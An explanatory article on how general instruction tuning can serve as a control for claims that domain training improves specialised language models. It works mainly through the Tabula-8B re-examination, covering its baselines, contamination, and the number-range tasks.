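# General instruction tuning as a control for claims about specialised AI models

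## What a specialised model claims, and which comparison tests it

A general-instruction control tests whether an AI model built for one field, such as medicine or the analysis of tables, owes its improvement to material from that field. Developers usually make such a model by training a general language model further on the field's material, and they often credit that material when the model scores higher on the field's tests. But the same training also teaches the model to follow prompts and to answer in the form a test expects. To separate these effects, an experimenter can train the same general model on everyday requests and answers with nothing from the field in them, then give it the same test. Any improvement in this second model can't come from the field's material. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, used this control for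 Tabula-8B, a language model that makes predictions from tables, and found that training without any tables recovered most of the improvement on ordinary classification tasks.

### From a general model to a specialist

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model may treat as part of a pattern and follow with a request for a cake recipe.

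In instruction tuning, developers collect pairs of a request and a good answer, then adjust the model to make each answer more probable given its request (formally, they minimise the average of −log p(answer | request)). *Specialist or Generalist?* (Shi, Su and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which about a thousand pairs were enough to produce a competent general assistant. Alpaca, a widely used set of about 50,000 pairs, contains requests such as "Give three tips for staying healthy".

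Domain training is further training on material from one field. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google made its MedGemma models by training Gemma 3, a general model, on data that included X-rays, pathology images and medical exam questions. Domain training can overlap with instruction tuning, because the domain material may itself consist of requests and answers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes instruction tuning as an effective way to turn a general model into a domain expert.

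Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes each large weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product it adds: W + (α/r)BA. The control that Gorla and Puduppully trained set the rank r to 8. At that rank, LoRA learns about 65,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, while full fine-tuning would adjust almost 17 million.

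A tester can then ask the model a question zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt, or few-shot, with some. For example, a table row might give a date, the rainfall and the temperature, and the model must choose between sun, rain and snow. A four-shot prompt first gives four other rows with their answers. These examples don't change the model's weights. Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) warn in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced Tabula-8B, that other authors also say "few-shot" when a model trains on the examples.

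A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. MedQA, which appears repeatedly in medical papers, has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A baseline is any score used for comparison, and a control is a baseline built to match the model under study in everything except the one factor of interest. For example, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) used a group of older models as the control group and fine-tuned those same models on data resembling the test to create the treatment group.

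### Three claims

Papers on specialised models tend to make three claims without separating them. One is that the model is useful. The *MedGemma Technical Report* presents its models as a foundation on which developers can build medical applications. The test is to try the model on the work it is meant for and count the errors that matter there. A hospital that wants help drafting X-ray reports doesn't need to know which part of the training produced the skill.

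Another claim is that the model beats its rivals. Gardner and colleagues report that Tabula-8B, given between 1 and 32 solved examples, was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN, two prediction methods made for tables. Testing this claim requires competently tuned rivals and the same test items for every model. This claim too can be true regardless of why the model wins.

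The last claim is that domain training caused the gain. Gardner and colleagues make this claim when they attribute Tabula-8B's lead over its starting model, Meta's Llama 3-8B, to their training on tables. It implies that the same starting model would not have made that gain if its further training had left out the tables, but nobody has built that model yet. This is the only claim that needs the general-instruction control. Whether it is true matters in practice because anyone who accepts it has a reason to collect more domain data, which can be expensive. The collection used to train Tabula-8B holds four million tables.

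### What else the training changes

A base model may learn at least four things as it is trained into a domain model. It may learn facts and patterns of the field, which is what the causal claim is about. It may learn to follow instructions in general. It may learn the format of a test, such as one that requires copying one option exactly from a list. And it may memorise test items if these or their answers are in the training data. For example, MedGemma's developers avoided the original split of one radiology benchmark because some images appeared in both the training and test parts. A comparison between the base model and the finished specialist is confounded because all four change at once.

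An experiment on clinical diagnosis shows how much format familiarity can matter. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained models on a single solved case and then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding whichever diagnosis a model itself gave most often. This procedure teaches almost no new medical knowledge, yet Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than random guessing, to 42.3%. A version of MedGemma that already had both medical training and instruction tuning rose from 69.4% to 86%, so familiarity with a particular test can raise scores beyond what both kinds of training provide. To check whether models merely overfitted the questions they practised on, Wang and Heckel trained them on one half of a mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other. Scores on the two halves were nearly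 the same.

They also applied the procedure to mathematics models. In the original papers, specialised descendants of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored it by an average of 27 points. After the base model and its descendants had all received the same practice, the average lead almost disappeared. One descendant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, kept an advantage. Equal practice therefore does not remove every difference, and a lead that remains afterwards deserves more credit than one measured without it.

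Format familiarity is easy to confuse with contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models to tell the two apart. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models from after November 2023 outscored older models trained with the same amount of compute. The newer models had no lead on two other benchmarks, which scored a model by the probability it assigned to each possible completion. But when the researchers rewrote those two benchmarks as multiple-choice questions in the MMLU style, the newer models scored higher on them too. Since the content of the questions had not changed, practice with multiple choice explains the lead better than memorised items do.

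Confounding can also hide a real gain in knowledge. *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation* (2024) found that further training on raw text from the target field lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models by an average of 0.8 points on F1, a measure of correct answers that runs to 100. The paper attributes the drop to the new training interfering with the earlier instruction tuning. A model could in principle learn a good deal of medicine this way and still score lower on a medical test.

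### Five comparisons

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-class baseline | Whether accuracy exceeds what the most common answer would earn | Where the skill came from |
| Untouched starting model | The total effect of the added training | Which part of the training had the effect |
| General-instruction control | How much of the gain is available without domain material | Whether the rest is knowledge, format or memorised items |
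| Rival model of another design | Which model does better on this test | Why it does better |
| Much larger general model | Whether the specialist is worth using when the large model is available | Whether domain training helped the specialist |

The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In one set of patient records that Gorla and Puduppully use, "no stroke" is correct 94.9% of the time, so a model with 94.9% accuracy may have learned nothing about strokes. A model can also fall below the baseline and still have learned something, if it catches some rare cases but raises false alarms. Gorla and Puduppully therefore recommend also reporting Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

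The usual evidence for the causal claim is a comparison with the starting model before fine-tuning. Gardner and colleagues write that this comparison "isolates the effects of the fine-tuning process", which is true, but those effects include changes in answering habits. They add that it controls for test items in the pretraining data, because both models saw the same data. This control is only partial, because a base model that does not answer in the expected form may fail to produce an answer it has memorised. Starting from a model that already has instruction tuning makes the comparison fairer, although the two models can still differ in how familiar they are with the test format.

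A general-instruction control trains two copies of one starting model, one on domain data and the other on general instructions. Either could score higher. Shi and colleagues compared general tuning with tuning on 10,000 examples of the target task, and the general models scored lower on every task. The general model tuned on 52,000 pairs trailed by 6 points in classifying Yelp reviews and by more than 30 on questions of factual knowledge. The specialists had been trained on the same tasks used in the test, so these margins include the benefit of familiarity with the format. The gap between the two copies is therefore an upper limit on what domain knowledge contributed to the score only if nothing in the domain training lowered the specialist's score.

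A control can also be too strong, because general instruction sets sometimes contain examples of the task under test. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the training data for Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of the LLaMA model, and found 33 examples of a benchmark on whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna scored 10.6% above LLaMA on that benchmark, while Alpaca, whose data had no such examples, improved by 3.1%. The two training sets differ in other ways too, so the 33 examples may not explain the whole difference, but they show why there should be rules for choosing control data.

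A specialised model differs from a rival of another design in nearly every respect. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares Google's four-billion-parameter medical model with Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of similar size from Alibaba. The general model scores higher on MedQA, 76.8% to 69.1%, while MedGemma scores higher on questions about pathology images, 70.0% to 41.8%. Both results are useful to a buyer, but neither measures the effect of medical training, because the two models were not trained from the same base model.

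When a specialised model is compared with a much larger general one, the difference in size obscures the effect of specialised training. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 95.1% on MedQA, 26 points above MedGemma 1.5, but medical training could still have helped the smaller model a lot, a little or not at all. A win for the specialised model is also hard to interpret. MedGemma 1.5 scores 49.4 to Gemini's 12.2 at describing whole pathology slides, on a measure of overlap with the wording of a reference report. Google had trained MedGemma on about 336,000 slides with their reports, partly using that overlap as the reward, so some of its lead may come from learning how pathologists phrase a diagnosis.

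### Three measures

Let S be the accuracy of the specialised model, C that of the control, B that of the starting model and M the majority-class baseline, all on the same test items. Then:

- lift of the specialised model = S − M, in percentage points (for another model, put its accuracy in place of S)
- accuracy ratio = C / S
- share of the gain = (C − B) / (S − B)

With invented figures of B = 40%, C = 50%, S = 60% and M = 45%, the specialised model has a lift of 15 points and the control a lift of 5. The accuracy ratio of 83% overstates how much the control recovered, because the starting model already has a ratio of 67% without any tuning. The share of the gain is 50%. Gorla and Puduppully report both kinds of figure for Tabula-8B, and their headline number, 92.2%, is an accuracy ratio.

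The share of the gain is a more direct answer to the causal question, because it subtracts what the starting model could do before either kind of training. It is also the same whether computed from accuracies or from lifts, since M cancels. However, it is unstable when the specialised model barely improves on the starting model, because the denominator is then small. A difference of a point or two in C can change the share greatly, and can even push it above 100% or below zero.

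A share of 50% means that training on general instructions alone was enough to produce an improvement half as large as the specialised model's. It does not mean that half of the specialised model's improvement came from learning to follow instructions. That model may have reached the same accuracy another way, for instance by learning a pattern in the field that happens to give the right answers to the same test items.

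## Tabula-8B and the control that had seen no tables

People who need predictions from a table usually train a new model for each table. A hospital can train a model on its own records to predict which patients will return within a month, but that model can't predict house prices. Gardner and colleagues wanted a single model that could take an unfamiliar table, read a few solved rows and fill in the missing column for other rows. Their starting model, Llama 3-8B, can use the meaning of a column's name, while methods such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, use only the values.

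### How Tabula-8B learned from tables

A language model needs each table row as text. *A Tale of Two Audits* (Puduppully, 2026) illustrates the conversion with a hospital table. One row describes a 67-year-old man with chest pain, and the column to predict is "readmit". The text starts with an instruction to predict "readmit" and the allowed answers, yes and no. Every other cell becomes a short sentence, such as "The age is 67" or "The sex is M". The text ends with a request for the value of "readmit", the allowed answers again, and a special marker where the model should begin its answer. Solved rows take the same form, each followed by its answer.

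To get enough rows, Gardner and colleagues started from TabLib, a public collection of 627 million tables gathered from web pages and GitHub. Most of the collection was unsuitable, including system logs and fragments of software documentation. They removed tables that were not in English, contained code or personal details, or had too many empty cells. The resulting dataset, T4, has about four million tables and 2.1 billion rows. A program then chose a column to predict in each table, at random from those that passed a few checks. When a table had suitable columns of both categories and numbers, the program chose a category column nine times out of ten.

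Gardner and colleagues trained all of Llama 3-8B's weights for six days on eight graphics processors. They used about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), less than a tenth of T4. They trained the model only to make the right answer more probable given the text before it, not to write tables of its own.

Each of Tabula-8B's training sequences also contained several rows from the same table, and the model could use the earlier rows, with their answers, to predict a later one. This gave it a lot of practice with few-shot prompts. To see whether the practice mattered, the researchers trained two smaller versions, one with access to earlier rows and one without. The version without access gained nothing from up to eight solved examples in the prompt, and its accuracy fell when more were added. Training on T4 therefore taught at least one skill, using solved rows, that is neither a fact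 about any table nor ordinary instruction following.

### The original evidence

Gardner and colleagues tested Tabula-8B on 329 datasets from five existing collections. The largest, UniPredict, contributed 169 datasets from Kaggle, a site for data sharing and prediction contests. On UniPredict, Tabula-8B averaged 60% accuracy with one solved example, while XGBoost and TabPFN each needed 16 to reach that level. Its advantage was smaller in collections with uninformative column names, and it only matched the other two on tables made up entirely of numbers.

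Gardner and colleagues compared Tabula-8B carefully with XGBoost and TabPFN, tuning the settings of those two where they could and repeating each test with ten different draws of training rows. They also checked whether Tabula-8B depended on column names by replacing them with labels such as "X1" and "X2". Accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points with 16 examples but barely changed with 32, which suggests that with 32 examples the model was relying mostly on the values.

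Gardner and colleagues had weaker evidence about what caused the gain. With no solved examples, the base Llama 3-8B did worse than random guessing and trailed Tabula-8B by about 50 points. A single example raised its accuracy sharply. They suggested that the base model needed a few examples to identify the task and the input and output format. If so, part of Tabula-8B's lead over the base model came from having learned how to answer.

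Gardner and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models, Anthropic's Claude Instant and Claude 3 Sonnet, on some of the datasets. Given more than three examples, both did worse on average than every other baseline, and the researchers suggested that instruction tuning might have weakened the models' ability to learn from data. But the Claude models weren't built from Llama 3-8B, as Tabula-8B was, so this comparison can't show what instruction tuning would have done to Llama 3-8B.

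### The control

Gorla and Puduppully tested this. They trained Llama 3-8B on about 50,000 requests and answers from a cleaned version of Alpaca, which they describe as containing no tabular data. One request is to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4. They made a single pass through the data in batches of 128, or about 390 updates, compared with 40,000 for Tabula-8B. They applied the updates to LoRA matrices of rank 8, with a scaling factor α of 16, attached to the attention and feed-forward layers.

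The Alpaca control and Tabula-8B were both trained from the same base model, and Tabula-8B had received no general instruction tuning. Gorla and Puduppully gave both models and the untouched base model the same table rows, written as text, with four solved examples in each prompt. Each model chose the most probable token at every step, so its output did not depend on chance.

The two models' prompts were not identical. Tabula-8B's prompts used the special markers from its training. For the control, Gorla and Puduppully replaced these markers with the headings of the Alpaca format and added an instruction to predict the correct value. This seems fair, since a model tested in an unfamiliar format would be at a disadvantage.

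They ran the test on all but four of the UniPredict datasets, because they could not run the models on those four. The remaining 165 include 64 with two possible answers and 55 with more than two. In the other 46, the answer is the range in which a number falls. These raise separate formatting problems, so the results below cover only the first 119.

### What 94.9% means for the stroke records

On the stroke records, Tabula-8B's accuracy of 94.9% exactly matches the score of always answering "no stroke", so its lift is zero.

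Cohen's kappa gives the same verdict. It is defined as

κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is the accuracy to expect from how often the model gives each answer and how often each is correct. For a model that always answers "no stroke", chance agreement equals accuracy and κ is zero. Tabula-8B's κ on these records was 0.000.

Gardner and colleagues list results for the same dataset, but give only the score of random guessing, 50%, beside them. Tabula-8B's 97.7% on their sample of at most 128 patients looks impressive by comparison. But XGBoost scored 95.1% after training on just four patients. Four patients drawn at random would all be free of stroke about 81% of the time (0.949⁴), so XGBoost probably had no stroke cases in its training data and predicted "no stroke" for every patient.

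The majority-class baseline also has a weakness, because Gorla and Puduppully computed it from the test set's answers, which a model given only four examples doesn't have. If 55% of rows have one answer and 45% the other, four examples will often suggest that the wrong one is more common. A model may fall slightly short of the baseline only because of this disadvantage, although it would still be hard to recommend to anyone who already knows which answer is more common.

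### Three readings of one result

Averaged over the 119 datasets, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Lift over majority answer | Datasets at or below the majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B, untouched | 47.7% | −9.4 points | 75.6% |
| Alpaca control | 58.6% | +1.6 points | 60.5% |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | +6.5 points | 50.4% |

The 92.2% in the conference abstract, *The Illusion of Generalization*, is the instruction-tuned model's accuracy (58.6%) divided by Tabula-8B's (63.5%), calculated before rounding. This ratio overstates how much of the benefit of training on tables came from general instructions, because always giving the most common answer would score about 57.0% on these datasets (accuracy minus lift), which is already 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. Even the base model, with no further training, reaches 75% by this measure.

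The accuracy ratio is useful to someone who already has the control and cares only about the number of correct answers. They would get about five more per hundred by switching to Tabula-8B. The ratio doesn't measure how much of Tabula-8B's skill the control acquired.

The share of the gain is lower:

(58.6 − 47.7) / (63.5 − 47.7) = 10.9 / 15.8 = 69%

Training on general instructions produced an improvement about two-thirds as large as training on tables did. This undermines the original argument that the whole difference came from training on T4. It supports Gorla and Puduppully's case better than the 92.2% figure does.

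A third calculation favours Tabula-8B. It compares the two models' lifts, meaning how far each scores above what the most common answer would earn. The control's lift is only about a quarter of Tabula-8B's (1.6 / 6.5).

The two percentages differ so much because the base model started far below the majority-class baseline. The first 9.4 points of the control's 10.9-point improvement only brought its average up to that baseline. Tabula-8B made the same 9.4-point gain and finished 6.5 points above the baseline.

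One dataset, on mushrooms, illustrates the pattern. It has two possible answers, and the more common one is correct 51.1% of the time. The base model scored 9.7%. Choosing at random would have scored about 50%, so most of its outputs probably matched neither answer. The control scored 55.7%, little better than chance, and Tabula-8B scored 76.7%. The control achieved 69% of Tabula-8B's gain over the base model, the same share as in the full set, but most of its improvement could have come from giving valid answers rather than from telling the mushrooms apart.

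The control's share of the gain also depends on how well the prompt suited the base model. If a better prompt had raised Llama 3-8B's average by 5 points, to 52.7%, and the other two scores had not changed, the control's share would have fallen from 69% to 55% without any new evidence about training on tables. The ratio of the lifts would have stayed the same. Anyone quoting the 69% should therefore say how the base model was prompted, or at least give its score.

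### How firm the remaining gap is

A lead of 4.9 points is small enough that it could be noise. Tabula-8B scored higher than the control on 73 of the 119 datasets, and the control matched or beat it on the other 46. If neither model were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

That calculation treats the datasets as independent, which they are not. Ten of them have the same majority-class baseline, 65.1%, and appear to be copies of one table of diabetes records. Tabula-8B's accuracy on these copies ranged from 67.7% to 71.4%, and the control's from 66.4% to 70.3%. So details such as which rows served as examples can change accuracy on one dataset by three or four points. Averaging removes much of this noise, so Tabula-8B's lead is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than 119 independent datasets would provide.

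The two models also differed widely on individual datasets, in both directions. The control beat Tabula-8B at predicting gender, 84.4% to 73.2%, and at classifying the sentiment of financial news, 69.4% to 64.1%. Tabula-8B won by 30 points on a dataset of German financial technology companies and by 44 on a table of company employees. The median lift was zero for Tabula-8B and −1.5 points for the control. On a typical dataset, then, neither model did better than always guessing the most common answer, and a minority of datasets produced most of Tabula-8B's advantage.

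A large lead over the control doesn't always mean that Tabula-8B learned to predict. On the Kaggle dataset "Pakistan Intellectual Capital", Tabula-8B scored 64.9% and the control scored 28.1%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 65.0%. The whole 37-point lead comes from the control scoring below that baseline.

### Leaked data and the remaining gap

Gorla and Puduppully attribute what the control did not recover to contamination. They found test rows, or facts that give away the answers, in T4 for several of the datasets on which Tabula-8B did best. To see how much this mattered for ordinary classification, they removed five suspect datasets: two about Pokémon, and one each about Peloton workouts, women's employment and courses on the teaching site Udemy. The Udemy task was suspect for another reason, since the course titles reveal their subjects.

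| Measure | All 119 datasets | Without the five |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lift of Tabula-8B | +6.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Mean lift of the control | +1.6 points | +0.3 points |
| Mean lift of Llama 3-8B | −9.4 points | −10.4 points |
| Gap between Tabula-8B and the control | 4.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Control's share of the gain | 69% | 73% |
| Control's lift divided by Tabula-8B's | 25% | about 7% |

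The gap fell by only 0.8 points, whereas it should have nearly disappeared if these five datasets were responsible for it. The five account for about a fifth of the summed differences across all datasets, which is a lot for so few but leaves most of the gap unexplained.

Removing them also raises the control's share of the gain to 73%, which Gorla and Puduppully report as further support for their view. But on the remaining 114 datasets, the control has almost no lift over always giving the most common answer, while Tabula-8B keeps a lift of 4.3 points. The control had done very well on some of the excluded datasets where general knowledge of language is enough, scoring 94.2% on Udemy courses, for instance.

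Gorla and Puduppully also write that eight of the ten datasets contributing most to the gap show contamination. That count fits their list of the ten datasets on which Tabula-8B was most accurate, but five of those are number-range tasks outside the 119. Among the 119, they document no leak for several of the tables with the largest gaps, including those on company employees and German firms. Another covers the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition, where Tabula-8B scored 93.9% and the control 59.3%.

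Those tables may be contaminated too. T4 was too large for Gorla and Puduppully to search in full, and they looked mainly for rows from the top performers. They say their search can prove contamination but can't rule it out.

A model that has memorised a table may not need solved examples, so its scores without them are further evidence of whether it has. In Gardner and colleagues' results, Tabula-8B scored 64.1% on the company employees table with no examples and 53.9% with four. It was evidently drawing on something other than the examples, perhaps the meaning of the columns or a copy of the table in T4. On the mushrooms table, it scored 55.5% with no examples, 73.4% with four and 96.1% with 32. This improvement is consistent with learning from the examples and hard to explain by memory of the answers alone.

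Contamination may therefore still explain part of the gap in ordinary classification, but the test with five datasets removed gives little reason to think it explains the whole gap.

### Other differences between the two branches

The branches differ in more than the presence of tables, so a gap between them does not isolate the contribution of training on tables, although Gorla and Puduppully write that it does. Tabula-8B received about a hundred times as many updates, and they changed all of its weights. It had also trained on several solved rows at a time, the same format as the test. Some of its 4.9-point lead may come from these advantages rather than from the tables' content.

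Gorla and Puduppully justify using LoRA by citing earlier work in which it matched full fine-tuning for instruction tuning at this scale. They add that if full fine-tuning were better, it would only have raised the control's score and strengthened their conclusion. This is a reasonable defence of the 69%, but it is also a reason to doubt that the remaining 31% measures knowledge of tables, since full fine-tuning might have reduced it.

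It is harder to decide whether practice with solved rows should count as part of the format. Gardner and colleagues could reply that learning from a few rows of an unfamiliar table is the ability they set out to teach. A third model, trained on few-shot prompts with ordinary text in place of tables, would help decide this. If it closed the gap, the skill could be learned without tables, even though Tabula-8B learned it from them.

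The number of examples matters for the same reason. Gorla and Puduppully tested with only four, while the original claim covered up to 32. Gardner and colleagues found that Tabula-8B kept improving as they added examples, while Llama 3-8B improved little. Nobody has reported how the Alpaca control performs with 32 examples. If it resembles its starting model, the gap between it and Tabula-8B could be much wider with 32 examples than with four, which would strengthen the case for training on tables.

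The choice of datasets may also favour the control. UniPredict makes up half of the original 329 datasets, and Gardner and colleagues describe its column names as generally informative. A general model can use names like "age" or "alcohol" without having trained on a table. Many datasets in the other collections have columns called "Var1" and "Var2", which carry no such information. The 69% could be lower on those datasets, or it could be higher, since Tabula-8B itself had less of an advantage over its rivals there.

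These findings concern only one specialised model, Tabula-8B. Gorla and Puduppully chose it partly because Gardner and colleagues had released its training data, weights and test suite, which made the re-examination possible. They conjecture that their findings extend to other table models.

### After publication

No published reply from Gardner and colleagues had been found by early December 2026. Gorla and Puduppully recommend that future papers on table models include at least one instruction-tuned baseline that has not trained on tables. Others can also check Gorla and Puduppully's own control with little effort. Puduppully's project page, *TLM Illusion*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the username ratishsp, provides the LoRA weights, which anyone can add to Llama 3-8B. Running the missing 32-example test would require no new training.

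*Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, by Çelik and Purucker, cites the paper as one of several works behind a common belief that language models are poor at predicting from tables. Both work for Prior Labs, which develops the rival method TabPFN, so they have an interest in the matter, but they concede that nobody has exhaustive benchmark results to support the belief. Standard leaderboards leave language models out. Çelik and Purucker attribute this to the cost of running the models, the risk of contamination and the effect of how a table is converted to text.

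Çelik and Purucker also accept that language models do well when there are 64 or fewer labelled rows, the range in which Gardner and colleagues reported their gains. They ask whether anyone needs predictions from so few rows, or whether the task exists mainly because of how researchers build benchmarks.

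## Tabula-8B on number ranges: answer format and leaked data

In the remaining 46 datasets in the re-examination, the task is to predict a number, such as a price or a salary. To give Tabula-8B a fixed set of answers, Gardner and colleagues sorted the values in each target column, divided them into four groups of about equal size and asked which group a row belonged to. Gorla and Puduppully, in *The Illusion of Generalization*, call this quartile classification. Tabula-8B did far better on these tasks than the Alpaca control. Gorla and Puduppully argue that this lead came from practice with the answer format and from leaked data, although it looks like the best evidence that training on tables taught Tabula-8B something that general instructions could not.

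### A question that contains its answer

Puduppully explains the format with a table of California house values. The model reads a district's typical income, house age and location, then picks a range for the median house value, such as "greater than 2.65". No column contains that value, so the model has to estimate it.

The Bitcoin task requires much less. The model must choose the range that contains Bitcoin's closing price on a given day between 2014 and 2023. The four options, rounded and put in order here, are less than 764 dollars, 764 to 7,698, 7,698 to 20,297, and greater than 20,297. For 27 May 2019, the prompt gives the opening price (8,674.07), the high (8,907.17), the low (8,668.71), the trading volume and the adjusted close (8,805.78).

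An adjusted close is a closing price corrected for dividends and share splits. Bitcoin has neither, so its adjusted close equals its closing price. Here that is 8,805.78, which falls in the third range. The day's low and high are also in the third range, and the close must lie between them, so the answer would be clear even without the adjusted close. A short program could solve the task by looking up the adjusted close in the list of ranges.

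Tabula-8B chose correctly 99.1% of the time. This is evidence that it can match a number to a range, but not that it can forecast prices. The Alpaca control scored 32.6% with the same figures in its prompt, not much better than the 25% expected by chance. The base Llama 3-8B scored 17.5%. It scored zero on a set of Netflix share prices, so it evidently wasn't giving valid answers there.

### The effect on the average

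Tabula-8B's lift over the majority-class baseline depends heavily on the type of answer:

| Type of answer | Datasets | Mean lift | Median lift | At or below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four number ranges | 46 | +35.6 points | +32.9 points | 10.9% |
| One of several categories | 55 | +10.9 points | −0.3 points | 54.5% |
| One of two categories | 64 | +2.7 points | +2.5 points | 46.9% |

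Quartile tasks make up 28% of the datasets but account for 68% of the summed lift. Without them, Tabula-8B's mean lift drops from 14.6 points to 6.5. Of the 20 datasets on which Tabula-8B was most accurate, 11 are about stock prices.

Gorla and Puduppully also write that the quartile tasks drive Tabula-8B's strong average accuracy, but their figures don't support this. Its accuracy averages about 63% on the quartile tasks and 63.5% on the others. Its lift is larger on the quartile tasks because their baselines average about 27%, compared with 57% for the rest.

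A low baseline also leaves more room for lift. A perfect model could gain about 73 points on a typical quartile task, but only 5 on the stroke records. One way to allow for this is to divide the lift by the largest lift possible. By that measure, Tabula-8B achieved about half of the possible lift on the quartile tasks and 15% on the others. It therefore still did best on the quartile tasks, though by a smaller margin than the raw lifts suggest.

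### A second control

Tabula-8B's training included predicting number ranges. Whenever the program that prepared its data chose a column of numbers as the target, it divided the values into three to eight ranges, worded like "between 1 and 2.5". The Alpaca instructions contain nothing similar.

Gorla and Puduppully trained another control, Alpaca+Q, to separate this practice from knowledge of tables. They made 10,000 examples from 20 of the 46 quartile datasets, chosen at random, added them to the Alpaca data, and tested on the other 26.

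| Model | Mean lift, all 26 datasets | 12 stock and financial datasets | 14 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B, untouched | −16.7 points | not reported | not reported |
| Alpaca control | +5.6 points | not reported | not reported |
| Alpaca+Q | +25.8 points | +48.2 points | +6.7 points |
| Tabula-8B | +34.0 points | +66.1 points | +6.5 points |

The 71.3% in the paper's abstract is the part of the gap between the Alpaca control and Tabula-8B that Alpaca+Q closed:

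(25.8 − 5.6) / (34.0 − 5.6) = 20.2 / 28.4 = 71%

The small difference from 71.3% comes from rounding. This figure isn't comparable with the 69% for ordinary classification, because it is measured from the Alpaca control instead of the base model. Measured from the base model, the Alpaca control recovers 44% of the gain on quartile tasks and Alpaca+Q recovers 84%. General instructions alone therefore recovered much less here than in ordinary classification.

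Tabula-8B's remaining lead is entirely in the stock and financial group, where it is 17.9 points. The two models are level in the other group. Gorla and Puduppully conclude that practice with the answer format fully recovers Tabula-8B's performance once the risk of contamination is removed.

That conclusion depends heavily on which datasets were left for the test. Tabula-8B's mean lift is 35.6 points on all 46 quartile datasets and 34.0 on the 26 in the test, so it must be about 38 on the 20 that supplied the training examples. Only two of those 20, on gold and on shares in the games company Roblox, cover market prices. On the other 18, Tabula-8B's lift averages about 35 points, compared with 6.5 for the non-financial tables in the test. Tabula-8B scored 86.1% on a table of earthquakes and 75.6% on one of life expectancy, while the Alpaca control scored 45.6% and 35.3%.

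The non-financial tables randomly drawn for Alpaca+Q's test happened to be ones on which Tabula-8B did poorly, so a tie on them is weak evidence that Tabula-8B has no advantage outside finance. Some of the other 18 tables may also contain leaks or shortcuts, but finding out whether Alpaca+Q can match Tabula-8B on them would require at least one new draw.

### Table rows in the control's training data

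Each of the 10,000 examples added in Alpaca+Q is a table row with its answer, converted to text in the same way as Tabula-8B's rows, so Alpaca+Q is not a general-instruction control. These examples may have taught the model the wording of the ranges, but they may also have taught it to compare a number with the limits of a range, or to look for a column that nearly equals the one it has to predict, and those skills are hard to call format familiarity.

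Alpaca+Q's scores on ordinary classification datasets without ranges, listed in the paper's appendix, suggest that it learned more than the wording of ranges. On the table of company employees, it scored 50.8%, against 10.1% for the Alpaca control and 53.7% for Tabula-8B. On a table of Korean comics, it scored 83.8%, against 61.8% and 88.6%. However, the added examples sometimes lowered accuracy, as in recognising spam messages, where it fell from 90.3% to 76.1%.

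The gains could still come from format in a broader sense, if the added rows taught the model to copy one option exactly from a list. They could also come from better use of the other columns or the solved examples. Because the added rows were labelled table rows, the 71.3% doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity with ranges. A cleaner control would train the model on range questions that involve no table, such as which of four ranges contains a given number.

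The result does count against the need for millions of tables. Tabula-8B trained on about 24 million rows, at roughly 600 per update, while Alpaca+Q achieved three-quarters of Tabula-8B's gain on the quartile tasks with 10,000. Gorla and Puduppully make a different claim, which concerns whether a model needs any table data, not how much.

#### Relatives in the test set

Several of the 20 training datasets also resemble test datasets. These training datasets include the gold and Roblox prices, four tables of insurance costs, a table of exam scores and a table of IMDb films. The test includes share prices for Netflix, Tesla and Microsoft, another insurance table and another table of IMDb films.

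Share-price tables usually have the same columns, so a model could learn from Roblox's table to rely on the adjusted closing price and then do the same with Netflix's. On one set of Netflix prices, the Alpaca control scored 38.8%, Alpaca+Q scored 74.5%, and Tabula-8B scored 98.2%.

A more serious problem is that Alpaca+Q may have trained on some of the insurance test rows with their answers. It scored 83.4% on the insurance table in the test, well above Tabula-8B's 65.9% and the Alpaca control's 32.4%. Tabula-8B had similar scores on two of the insurance tables used for training (62.4% and 61.7%), and the baselines were also nearly equal, so the tables may be versions of the same data, as the ten diabetes tables in this benchmark appear to be. Gorla and Puduppully write that holding out the 20 datasets rules out exposure to test data, but this is true only if none of them has a copy among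 the other 26, and they report no check for copies.

The paper does not list the datasets in each group, so it is unclear whether this insurance table produced the tie outside finance. If the table is one of the 14 other datasets, removing it would turn the tie into a lead of about 1.2 points for Tabula-8B. If it is in the stock and financial group, removing it would leave the tie as it is and widen Tabula-8B's lead in that group from 17.9 points to about 21.

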